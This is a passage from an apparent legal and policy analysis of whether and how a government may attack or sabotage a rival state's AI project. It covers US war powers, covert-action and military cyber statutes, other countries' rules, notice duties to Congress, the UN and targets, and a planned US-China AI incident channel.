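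Mazarr proposes something similar for society as a whole, including stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for operating after serious disruption. He would also have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience also brings a competitive advantage, because a country gains from AI only what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. These proposals all come from RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr also helped write its critique of MAIM, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Mueller warns that protection is expensive, with most of the cost upfront, and that an adversary can attack whatever weak points remain.

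Last resort requires a state to try only those alternatives that have a reasonable chance of averting the danger, since someone can always propose more talks. Whether resilience is such an alternative depends on which danger the government fears. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a state with well-protected nuclear forces could survive alongside a rival that had superintelligence, so fear of domination would not make an attack the last resort. Resilience would fail if superintelligence could defeat any defence, but the attacker would have to show this about a technology that does not exist. Stronger infrastructure would help against limited accidents, but probably not against an uncontrolled system able to overpower every government. In that case, a warning to the rival or a joint shutdown seems more promising.

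A government that is racing could also offer to slow down instead of acting pre-emptively. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that each country should race whatever the other does, because a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American restraint. A state that has never made such an offer cannot easily claim to have exhausted peaceful means.

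MAIM complicates the choice to build resilience instead of attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Mueller observes that most protective measures add little offensive power. A government that accepts the first view may treat a rival's purely defensive measures as a reason to attack. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because strengthening power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems does not protect a project to build superintelligence.

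Resilience takes years to build, so a government surprised by a rival's breakthrough might truthfully say that it was too late to build it, but it would have to explain why it had not started earlier. If it had spent the preceding years preparing to sabotage its rival while neglecting its own defences, it would have helped to create the emergency, which could defeat a plea of necessity.

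## Who inside a state may give the order?

In the United States, the authority to order an attack on a foreign AI project depends on the means used. Only the president can order an air strike or a covert action, and lawyers disagree about whether an air strike would also need a vote in Congress. The defence secretary, and perhaps a general, might be able to order a cyber operation against the same project.

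| Route | Legal basis | Who decides | What may be delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | A vote of Congress, or the president's claimed power under Article II of the Constitution | The president, with or without Congress | Planning, timing and execution |
| Covert action by an intelligence agency | A presidential finding under 50 U.S.C. 3093 | The president personally | Execution and, under a broad finding, the choice of individual operations |
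| Military cyber operation | 10 U.S.C. 394 and classified presidential rules | The president or the defence secretary | Approval of some operations, within limits the president sets |

### An open strike

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and fund it. Article II makes the president commander in chief. An early draft would have let Congress "make" war, but in August 1787 James Madison and Elbridge Gerry persuaded the Constitutional Convention to write "declare" instead, so that the president could still repel sudden attacks. That reason supports pre-emptive action against an imminent attack fairly well, but not preventive action against a more distant threat.

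Presidents have since claimed much more. Their main legal support comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, a part of the Justice Department whose advice the executive branch treats as binding. Courts have rarely ruled on these questions, so the office's lawyers argue largely from what earlier presidents did and Congress tolerated. *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), one of the office's opinions, cites a count of at least 125 occasions when a president acted without express authorisation. It adds that since 1973 presidents have sent Congress more than eighty reports of hostilities that did not rely on a statute.

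The Office derives a two-part test from this history. Administrations of both parties have used the test, according to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*. First, the president must be able to reasonably determine that the operation serves important national interests. Second, the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. The Office limits that term to prolonged and substantial fighting, which typically exposes American forces to significant risk over a substantial period.

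In 2011 the Office approved an air campaign in Libya that lasted more than a week and used over 600 missiles and precision-guided munitions. It relied on the American interest in regional stability and in the credibility of the UN Security Council, which had authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. In the much smaller 2018 operation in Syria, the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites linked to chemical weapons, and all 105 missiles landed within a few minutes. The Security Council had not authorised this attack, so the Office relied on regional stability, the humanitarian crisis and the deterrence of chemical weapons. It accepted the last of these although it knew of no earlier president who had used it to justify force under domestic law. A president could cite that decision as precedent for adding a rival's superintelligence to the accepted grounds for force.

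The Office of Legal Counsel has already approved a strike on a laboratory, since one of the Syrian targets, the Barzeh centre, did research and development. A strike on an AI laboratory that has harmed nobody would be different, because the American government had concluded that Syria was using chemical weapons repeatedly, and the Syrian strikes responded to an attack that had killed dozens of people six days earlier.

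### A nuclear-armed rival's data centre

A president could easily satisfy the national-interest part of the test. The Office does not judge how valuable an interest is, and the president needs only a reasonable basis for invoking it. The American Constitution Society (2018) calls this theory a blank check in effect, since no president would claim to use force without a national interest. Evidence far too weak to prove necessity under international law could be enough to satisfy this part of the test.

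Whether a strike would amount to war is harder to judge. A dozen missiles fired at one data centre in one night, with no troops on the ground, would resemble the Syrian operation. In judging that operation, the Office's lawyers looked beyond the first strike and considered whether fighting might spread to Syria's allies Russia and Iran. They were told that this was unlikely, and they noted that planners had tried to reduce the risk by choosing targets away from Russian soldiers, striking at about four in the morning to spare civilians, and using an existing channel with Moscow to keep aircraft apart.

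Most of these precautions would be of little use in a strike on China or Russia itself. The United States could still attack at night and avoid nearby homes, but it could not avoid confronting a nuclear power. A warning would also give the developers time to copy their model and move it. Mazarr estimates that each country has hundreds of relevant targets, which suggests that one night of strikes might not be enough. A long campaign would be much harder to describe as something less than war.

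The president's argument that the strike is necessary would also weaken the argument that retaliation is unlikely. To justify the strike, the president would say that superintelligence may decide which countries survive. If the rival's leaders believe the same, they have strong reason to fight for their project. If they see the data centre as just an expensive building, they are less likely to retaliate, but they are also probably not racing to finish the project.

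The test is also unclear about small chances of enormous harm. Suppose officials put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 2 per cent, and such an exchange would kill ten million Americans. They could truthfully tell the lawyers that escalation was unlikely, even though the expected number of American deaths would be 200,000. The Office has said that some risk of escalation does not by itself turn an operation into a war, but it was not writing about attacks on the homeland of a nuclear power.

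A concern the Office raised in 1995 is more useful here. When it approved the deployment of troops to Bosnia, it wanted to avoid a situation in which Congress's power to declare war was "effectively foreclosed". Ground troops can create that situation because they are hard to withdraw once fighting starts, and nuclear retaliation could create it within an hour. On this reasoning, a president would need Congress's consent before bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centre, unless there were strong grounds to think the rival would not hit back.

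### The Venezuela memo

The Office has since made the test easier to pass. On 23 December 2025 it gave the White House a memo on the planned seizure of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The Justice Department released a redacted version on 13 January 2026, according to Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*. The lawyers kept both parts of the test, but Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, finds that they judged whether an operation was a war almost entirely by the danger to American forces. They took the 20,000 troops sent to Bosnia and to Haiti in the 1990s as a permissive baseline. They also thought that losing the whole strike force would not make the operation a war, and compared that loss with the casualties of Vietnam. In earlier opinions, the Office had considered several factors together, including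 whether an operation was defensive.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* reports that the lawyers called the risk that the raid would lead to war the most difficult part of their analysis. Strangely, they set that risk aside because officials had assured them there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or for unrest in Venezuela. The article calls this a theory of "not war by virtue of not planning", and contrasts it with the Syria opinion, which counted careful planning against escalation in the operation's favour.

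If the reasoning in the Venezuela memo were applied to AI, it would give a president a reason not to study the consequences of pre-emptive action. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends would make officials think about how China might retaliate and what the United States would do next. Those plans would be evidence that the government had foreseen a war. Skipping the exercise would therefore make the president's legal position easier to defend, but it would also make the policy much more dangerous.

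Even so, the Venezuela memo does not clearly cover a strike on a nuclear power. A nuclear exchange could kill far more Americans than the Vietnam War did, so the president's lawyers would still have to find that such an exchange was unlikely. In February 2026 Trump began a much larger campaign against Iran on his own constitutional authority, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anderson thinks that campaign tests the outer limits of the executive branch's own position.

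A president might avoid the test by invoking self-defence. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department suggested that defensive measures to protect Americans may not be subject to the usual constraints. Anderson says the scope of this exception remains unclear. The exception would be easiest to justify for a pre-emptive strike.

The UN Charter's ban on force would not stop the order inside the executive branch either. The administration follows a long-standing and much-contested opinion that the Charter does not limit the president's power under domestic law. Just Security objects that the Charter is a treaty ratified with the Senate's consent, and that the Constitution obliges the president to execute the law faithfully. As long as that opinion prevails, government lawyers can tell a president that a strike is constitutional without showing that it is lawful under international law.

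### A covert action

A president who wants to hide the American role usually orders a covert action, normally by the CIA. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the president first to sign a finding that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The Congressional Research Service (2019) explains that the same rule applies to the agency's covert cyber operations. A president who fears a rival's AI project would have little difficulty making either determination.

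The finding must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, the president must have a written record made at once and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will fund the action or play a significant part in it, and state whether the government expects to use third parties outside its control. A finding for a plan to sabotage a laboratory with the help of a foreign intelligence service would therefore have to disclose that help.

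A presidential finding cannot approve an action retroactively, so if officers disabled a data centre on their own initiative, the president could not legalise it afterwards. It also cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute. This limit does not cover international law, so a president could sign a finding for an intrusion that France would regard as a breach of sovereignty. But a finding does not enlarge the president's war powers. If a covert sabotage operation were likely to kill many people and start a war, the president would need the same constitutional authority as for an open strike.

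Under the U.S. Code, agencies also may not spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. Congress did not give itself a vote on each operation. The law requires presidents to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, but they do not need the committees' approval to go ahead.

The president can't delegate the finding but can make it broad. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed a secret finding two years earlier that let the CIA choose and carry out many cyber operations without asking the White House about each one. If the report is right, the president may decide on a category of targets, and an agency official may pick the data centre years later. The law sets no expiry date for a finding, so the official might even be acting on a previous president's decision.

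Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider covert action a particularly likely route for an AI-enabled first strike, in which a United States that already has very powerful AI uses it to cripple its adversaries. Under US law, one signature is enough to begin covert action, and the same would be true if the United States had fallen behind and wanted to sabotage the leader.

### A military cyber operation

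The armed forces can sometimes do in secret what an intelligence agency could do only under a presidential finding. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. When Congress wrote this exception in 1991, its committees meant operations under a military commander, connected with hostilities under way or expected. A secret cyber operation against a country at peace with the United States did not fit that description well. Officials disagreed for years over whether such operations needed a finding.

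Congress settled most of this dispute in 2018. Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the defence secretary to prepare for cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies, and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized". It covers operations short of hostilities and classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities. CIA officers would need a presidential finding to secretly corrupt a training run, but soldiers at Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, might not.

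Section 394 defines a clandestine operation partly by its purpose, such as deterring or defending against attacks or malicious cyber activity. Training an AI model is neither, so a preventive operation would be a poor fit. But the definition also covers operations that form part of a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". On a literal reading, such a direction alone would be enough. A president's lawyers would probably prefer this reading because it does not require them to show that the rival had done anything.

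The section is limited as a source of authority because somebody must still authorise each operation "appropriately". An order from the president or the secretary might be enough for an operation that merely slowed a rival's training run. If the operation caused fires and deaths, the president would need a vote of Congress or a claim of authority under Article II, as for a bombing. Another 2018 provision allows proportional action against a systematic campaign of cyberattacks on the United States by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It might cover a campaign to steal American models, but would not cover a country that only trained its own.

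Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that the division between traditional military activity and intelligence collection is outdated in cyberspace. An operation's label determines who must approve it beforehand and who reviews it afterwards, yet the two kinds of activity are hard to tell apart. An officer who enters a laboratory's network to spy on it may need only a few more commands to disrupt it. A White House that wanted fewer approvals could therefore assign the operation to the agency that needs fewer.

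### How far down can the decision go?

Until August 2018, a directive issued by Barack Obama required the president to approve cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, after several departments had reviewed them. Donald Trump then replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained in 2020 that the memorandum lets the president delegate defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and reportedly left most of the delegation in place.

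The memorandum is classified, so the public cannot see how far the delegation extends in 2026. Congress has at least considered extending it: a note in the U.S. Code calls for an assessment of whether the head of Cyber Command needs further delegated authority. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* credits Congress with recurring and constructive involvement in building these rules. That is fair with respect to the statutes, but they leave the most important choice, how much authority the president delegates, to the classified memorandum.

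Delegation makes sense against hackers because they can move between servers in minutes, and disrupting a server they have rented rarely starts a war. Disrupting a rival's largest AI project is also urgent if the project is about to begin automated AI research, but the consequences could be far worse. It seems unlikely that any president has knowingly delegated that decision. The greater danger is that a delegation meant for hackers' servers is worded so generally that it also covers a laboratory's computers, and that a commander with only minutes to decide reads it that way.

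### Britain, France, Germany, Israel and China

The United States, Britain and France each needed domestic authority for their joint strikes on Syria in April 2018, and none of them held a vote in its legislature beforehand. Germany supported the strikes politically but did not take part. The table covers open military force, for which the rules are clearer than for sabotage.

| State | Constitutional text | Who decides in practice | Is the legislature's prior consent required? |
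|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No single written text; the Crown's prerogative power over the armed forces | Prime minister and cabinet | By convention only, with exceptions |
| France | President heads the armed forces; parliament authorises a declaration of war (Articles 15 and 35) | President | By law, but only to declare war or to continue an intervention beyond four months |
| Germany | Basic Law bans preparations for aggressive war and limits the forces mainly to defence (Articles 26 and 87a) | Federal government, with the Bundestag | By law, except in urgent danger |
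| Israel | Basic Law: The Government requires a government decision to start a war | Prime minister and security cabinet | No |
| China | National People's Congress decides on war and peace; Central Military Commission directs the forces | Communist Party leadership, headed by Xi Jinping | By law for war, but the party controls the legislature |

British prime ministers have let the House of Commons vote on some wars since Tony Blair did so over Iraq in 2003. In August 2013 the Commons rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron abandoned it. Five years later Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without a vote, arguing that she had to act quickly and protect the operation's security. Breaking a convention is not illegal, though a prime minister who does so risks losing office. No comparable parliamentary convention covers sabotage by the intelligence services.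 A secretary of state can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful under British law, using section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

The French rule is law, but a one-night raid would end long before the four-month limit. French presidents, like most other leaders, have also stopped declaring war, so the requirement for a declaration constrains them very little.

Germany makes a preventive strike especially hard to authorise. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must generally consent before the armed forces join an armed operation, and a 2005 statute sets out the procedure. In urgent danger the government may act first and seek consent immediately afterwards. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must withdraw the troops, though this has little effect if the operation is already over. A larger obstacle is the Basic Law's ban on preparing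 a war of aggression, which no Bundestag vote can lift. It is less clear whether the consent rule covers covert cyber sabotage by soldiers, since it was made for armed deployments.

Israeli law gives the decision to a group of ministers. The government must approve a war, or major military action that is very likely to lead to one, before the state begins it. Since 2018 the government has been able to delegate this decision to the security cabinet. The Knesset has no vote. Ministers who disagree can at least argue with the prime minister before the order is given, an opportunity that American law does not guarantee to members of the president's cabinet.

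On paper, China's legislature has more power over war than Britain's. Between sessions of the National People's Congress, its Standing Committee may proclaim a state of war only if the country suffers an armed attack or must honour a mutual defence treaty. Neither ground covers a pre-emptive attack on a foreign laboratory. In practice, the party leadership decides. It sent troops into Vietnam in 1979 without a declaration of war from the legislature, calling the operation a "self-defensive counterattack". Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, and Chinese rules give the chairman overall responsibility for its decisions. A revised National Defence Law, in force since 2021, lists threats to China's "development interests" among the grounds for mobilisation. A foreign attempt to cripple Chinese AI would clearly be such a threat, and a foreign project that threatened to leave China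 behind might be one too.

Only Germany, then, has a legal rule that would normally require a vote before a short strike. When a government chooses sabotage by its intelligence services instead, a few people in the executive usually make the decision.

### Executive discretion or prior consent

The traditional argument for letting the executive decide is speed, and it is a strong argument in cases of pre-emption. In cases of prevention, secrecy is the better argument. An open debate on whether to disable a particular data centre would tell the rival which building to protect, and the attack might then fail after the diplomatic damage had been done. Publicity could also make escalation more likely, because a government can choose to ignore quiet sabotage but may feel bound to retaliate if it has watched a foreign parliament vote for the attack.

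Past practice also favours the executive. Turley (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury*, sympathises with critics who want Congress to declare war before such operations, but concludes that precedent favours the president. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, calls its opinions on the use of force "famously promiscuously permissive" in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*. He sees the real constraints as political, and notes that Congress and the public have rarely used them before a disaster. That describes American practice accurately, but a long record of presidents acting alone does not show that they were right to do so.

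The case for prior consent is that people in the attacking country would bear any retaliation, and no later vote could repair a mistake that led to a nuclear exchange. Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* argues that a system in which one person decides cannot be reconciled with a constitution that divides war powers. This objection is especially strong for AI because the evidence would be uncertain, few people in government could assess it, and a president's advisers might all share the same beliefs about how close superintelligence was. Having to persuade legislators who do not share those beliefs would sometimes expose weak evidence, but in October 2002 Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq on the basis of intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

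Prior consent could also make other countries feel safer. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show restraint by giving Congress a larger role in any first strike, because a president who then defied Congress would face greater political consequences. They regard this as one of several measures and doubt that any single one would reassure a frightened rival. An advocate of MAIM might object that a larger role for Congress would weaken deterrence, since a threat that depends on a vote is less believable.

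Congress has reconciled consent with speed before by authorising force in advance. In January 1955, when Communist China was shelling islands held by the Nationalists, Congress authorised President Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan against armed attack. Eisenhower could then have responded at once, and the public vote probably strengthened the deterrent. A legislature could likewise debate the red line for AI years ahead and leave the choice of target and timing secret. This would answer most of the argument that legislative approval is too slow and much of the argument that it would sacrifice secrecy.

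The parallel has two weaknesses. First, the 1955 resolution was tied to an armed attack, which everyone could recognise. A resolution on AI would have to define something like automated AI research and leave the president to judge, from secret intelligence, whether a rival had begun it. Presidents have stretched loose wording before, using the 2001 authorisation to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks to fight groups that did not exist at the time. Second, a law that openly authorised bombing a country for its research could itself be an unlawful threat of force.

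## Who must be told, and when?

A government that attacks a foreign AI project may owe notice to its own legislature, the UN Security Council, the target state and civilians near the target. Most of these duties apply only after the operation or can be set aside in an emergency, so the government can usually meet them without alerting its rival. The main exception is covert sabotage that the government wants to justify as self-defence, because the UN Charter would require it to report the action, which would reveal that it was responsible.

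| Recipient | Legal source | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | War Powers Resolution, sections 3 and 4 | Consultation beforehand where possible; written report within 48 hours of the start | No report if Congress has declared war |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Written report before a covert action starts | Eight leaders only, in extraordinary circumstances; or later notice "in a timely fashion", with reasons |
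| Defence committees of Congress | 10 U.S.C. 395 | Written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation | Covert actions; exercises to which every affected country consents |
| UN Security Council | UN Charter, Article 51 | Immediately after measures of self-defence | None |
| State that broke the law | Articles on State Responsibility, Article 52 | Before a countermeasure | Urgent countermeasures need no notice or offer of talks |
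| State about to be attacked | Hague Convention III (1907), Article 1 | Before hostilities, with no minimum interval | None in the text, but states rarely follow it |
| Civilians | Additional Protocol I (1977), Article 57, and customary law | Before an attack, early enough to be useful | When circumstances do not permit a warning |

### The legislature

The U.S. *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities or situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. It does not specify which members the president must consult or how long beforehand, and in practice the president decides when consultation is possible. When Donald Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi complained that he had not consulted Congress.

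The duty to report afterwards is firmer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* calls it the law's central provision. Within 48 hours, the president must write to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The report must explain why the president sent the forces, on what legal authority, and how large and long the operation is likely to be. Congress did not require the report to be public, and Trump classified his entire report on the Soleimani strike.

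An air strike on a rival's data centre would trigger this reporting duty, which covers both hostilities and the entry of combat-equipped forces into foreign airspace. Presidents have tended not to concede that they are in hostilities, because that would start a 60-day limit on the operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, presidents submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited the clause on hostilities. A soldier who disrupts a training run remotely from Maryland does not enter foreign airspace, and a president could argue that the disruption is not hostilities either. Congress has written separate rules for such operations.

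Covert action has the earliest deadline. Under section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president's finding must reach the intelligence committees of both chambers in writing before the action starts. The law allows 48 hours to write down an urgent decision, which summaries often mistake for the deadline for telling Congress. A president who approved sabotage by telephone would have two days to produce the document, but would still have to notify Congress before the sabotage began unless an exception applied.

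There are two exceptions. The first applies in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, when the president may restrict the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members must be told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give them access to the finding or explain to the eight why access has to stay restricted. A plan to sabotage a nuclear power's AI project would easily qualify, so these eight would probably be the first legislators to hear of it.

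The second exception lets the president tell nobody in Congress beforehand. The president must then inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the law sets no number of days. An earlier law also required "timely" notice. The Congressional Research Service (2006) recounts that in January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran. Some months later his CIA director, William Casey, reportedly agreed to give the Senate committee prior notice of certain first deliveries of military equipment. The committees learned of the missiles only after the press exposed the transfers that November. The Justice Department then advised that the word "timely" left the president almost complete freedom over when to give notice. Congress kept the word when it rewrote the law in 1991. George H. W. Bush told legislators that he expected to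 give notice within a few days, but he claimed a constitutional power to wait longer.

Even when a broad finding already covers an operation, the president must notify Congress if it is a "significant undertaking", on the same terms as for a new finding. In deciding what is significant, the president has to consider the risk of deaths, the cost, and whether exposure could seriously damage diplomatic relations. Crippling a leading Chinese laboratory would surely carry that diplomatic risk. So even if a finding several years old lets the CIA choose its own targets, the president should still notify Congress if it chooses such a laboratory.

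The armed forces would have more time to give notice of the same work. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist organisation, or a country with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities, and carries certain risks, such as at least a medium probability of political retaliation, unintended detection or wider damage. The secretary may also classify an operation as sensitive without any of these risks. A separate rule requires notice within 48 hours when the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

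The military makes those estimates. If planners rated every risk as low, the committees might hear of the operation only at their quarterly briefing on military cyber operations. That rating would be hard to defend for an attack on a rival's largest AI project, but easier for a small operation that slowed one laboratory. Preparation may also fall outside the 48-hour rule. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that the notice requirement leaves oversight unchanged for cyber operations that only prepare for a later physical attack. Congress has since revised the definition, which now depends on whether an operation is intended to achieve a "cyber effect". Placing malware in a data centre for possible use next year might still fall outside that definition, although the rival would consider it a serious threat.

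Military operations that count as covert action are exempt from section 395 because the rule on findings covers them. The choice between the CIA and Cyber Command therefore affects when Congress learns of an operation as well as who must approve it. At least eight members would normally know before the CIA acted, but the committees might not learn of a Cyber Command operation until two days after it had stopped the rival's machines.

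Other countries allow notice to follow military action. The French government must inform parliament within three days after a military intervention abroad begins, under Article 35 of the constitution. Israel's government must tell the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee as soon as possible after deciding on war or major military action. China's published laws appear to set no comparable deadline for telling the National People's Congress about a short strike or an act of sabotage. None of these arrangements requires a government to give its whole legislature advance notice of secret sabotage.

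### The Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council "immediately". The Charter does not define the word in hours or days. The United States reported its killing of Soleimani five days later.

A state that fails to report weakens its claim of self-defence but does not necessarily defeat it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that customary law does not make reporting a condition of lawful self-defence. But it also held that a failure to report may be evidence that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. The United States had sent no report about its own operations against Nicaragua, and the Court counted this against it.

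A state that strikes openly loses almost nothing by reporting the strike to the Security Council, because the target already knows what happened. Reporting a covert operation, however, means admitting responsibility for it. China, Russia and the United States are all permanent members of the Council, so an American report of sabotage in China would go to China's own ambassador. The UN also publishes these reports. A state might try leaving out the place and date, but the Council would learn hardly anything from a report that vague, and any useful detail would let the victim recognise the operation.

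A state can avoid this difficulty by maintaining that its sabotage was not a use of force, which leaves it nothing to report under Article 51. But it then can't claim self-defence, and must rely on countermeasures or necessity if the operation was otherwise unlawful. This position becomes untenable if the sabotage goes further than planned. Suppose a state meant only to interrupt a training run, but the resulting fire killed 20 technicians. It would have to either acknowledge and report the operation, or stay silent and weaken its claim to self-defence, the only defence that could cover the deaths.

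American law does not resolve this conflict. A president could tell the eight leaders in Congress everything about a covert attack, comply fully with section 3093, and still break the duty to tell the Council.

### The target

Before a state takes countermeasures, Article 52 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires it to call on the other state to stop its breach and repair the harm, and then to give notice of its decision to take them and offer to negotiate. For example, if foreign spies stole a model from a government's laboratory, that government would have to demand an end to the breach before disrupting a project built on the stolen model.

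The Article excuses urgent countermeasures from the notice and the offer of talks if the state needs them to preserve its rights. As written, this exception does not cover the initial demand. The International Law Commission justified the exception by pointing to a state that empties its bank accounts abroad as soon as it learns that they may be frozen. An AI developer could similarly copy two terabytes of model weights over a ten-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. A state that sabotages a stolen model as a countermeasure could therefore reasonably argue that notice would have defeated it, but if the state had known of the theft for months, it would have to show why the need was urgent.

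Britain goes further than the Commission. In a 2018 speech Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, denied that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because the warning could expose sensitive capabilities. This concern is serious because sabotage by cyberattack usually depends on a weakness that the target has not found, and even a vague warning may prompt the target to find and fix it. The attacker could then lose its access for this operation and for later ones. But the argument applies to nearly all cyber sabotage, so if governments accepted it in full, the duty to warn would rarely apply in cyberspace.

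Hague Convention III of 1907, which followed Japan's surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904, forbids its parties to begin hostilities against each other without previous and explicit warning. The warning may be a declaration of war that gives reasons, or an ultimatum that threatens war if the other side does not comply. The Convention also requires parties to notify neutral states without delay. China, Russia and the United States are all parties.

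The treaty remains in force, but states have largely ignored it since 1945. Even if states obeyed it, it would offer weak protection, because it sets no minimum time between the warning and the first shot, as the Tokyo war crimes tribunal noted when it considered Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. An ultimatum to close a data centre or face bombing would fall under the UN Charter's ban on threats, so a state without a good claim of self-defence cannot improve its legal position by sending one.

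George W. Bush's ultimatum of 17 March 2003 gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq but did not say when an attack would begin. Bush lost little by giving this warning, because Iraq could already see the invasion force and could not move out of its way. An AI developer given 48 hours, however, could send copies of its model to other sites, disperse its staff and disconnect its network.

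The law of armed conflict separately requires attackers to give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The United States is not a party to the 1977 protocol that contains this rule, but it accepts a customary duty to warn, with an exception where surprise is essential. An "attack" here means an act of violence, so the duty would cover a bombing but not the covert corruption of training data.

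How much a warning would weaken an attack depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. If the target is the only copy of a model, a few hours' notice may ruin the operation. The same notice matters much less when the targets are chips, power equipment and buildings, because nobody can move a large data centre in an afternoon. The defender could still prepare its air defences, which might justify silence when aircrews would be at risk. But an attacker that expected copies of the model to survive anyway could hardly claim that it kept quiet in order to destroy the model, and it would need some other reason for not giving staff time to leave.

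### The rival's leadership in a crisis

None of these duties requires a government to call a rival's leader when an AI system seems dangerous, but the United States and China have begun to arrange such contact by political agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi Jinping appeared convinced in November 2023 that an emergency channel on AI was needed. Talks in Switzerland the following year went badly. American participants recalled that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Both governments returned to the idea of a channel in May 2026, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company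 Anthropic.

The United States and China announced an agreement after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council called them "AI incidents". The two texts therefore seem to cover the same thing, and neither limits the channel to superintelligence in the strict sense. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the announcement set no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

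Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that broke into systems in either country. He pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both deliberate attacks that use AI and research accidents. None of the analysts suggested that a government would use the channel to give notice before sabotaging the other's laboratory.

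The channel did not appear to be working by late November 2026. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump promised "joint guardrails" after returning home, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. This understanding appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders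 agree on human control of military SI*, and it would not oblige either side to warn the other of anything.

Even a finished channel would work only if someone answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a telephone link. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis. That seems right, because officials who have exchanged routine reports for a year have some basis for judging whether an alarming one is honest.

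A working channel would also make it harder to plead necessity, because a government that had a direct line to its rival and never used it could hardly claim that sabotage was the only way to avert the danger.

### Which notices can come first?

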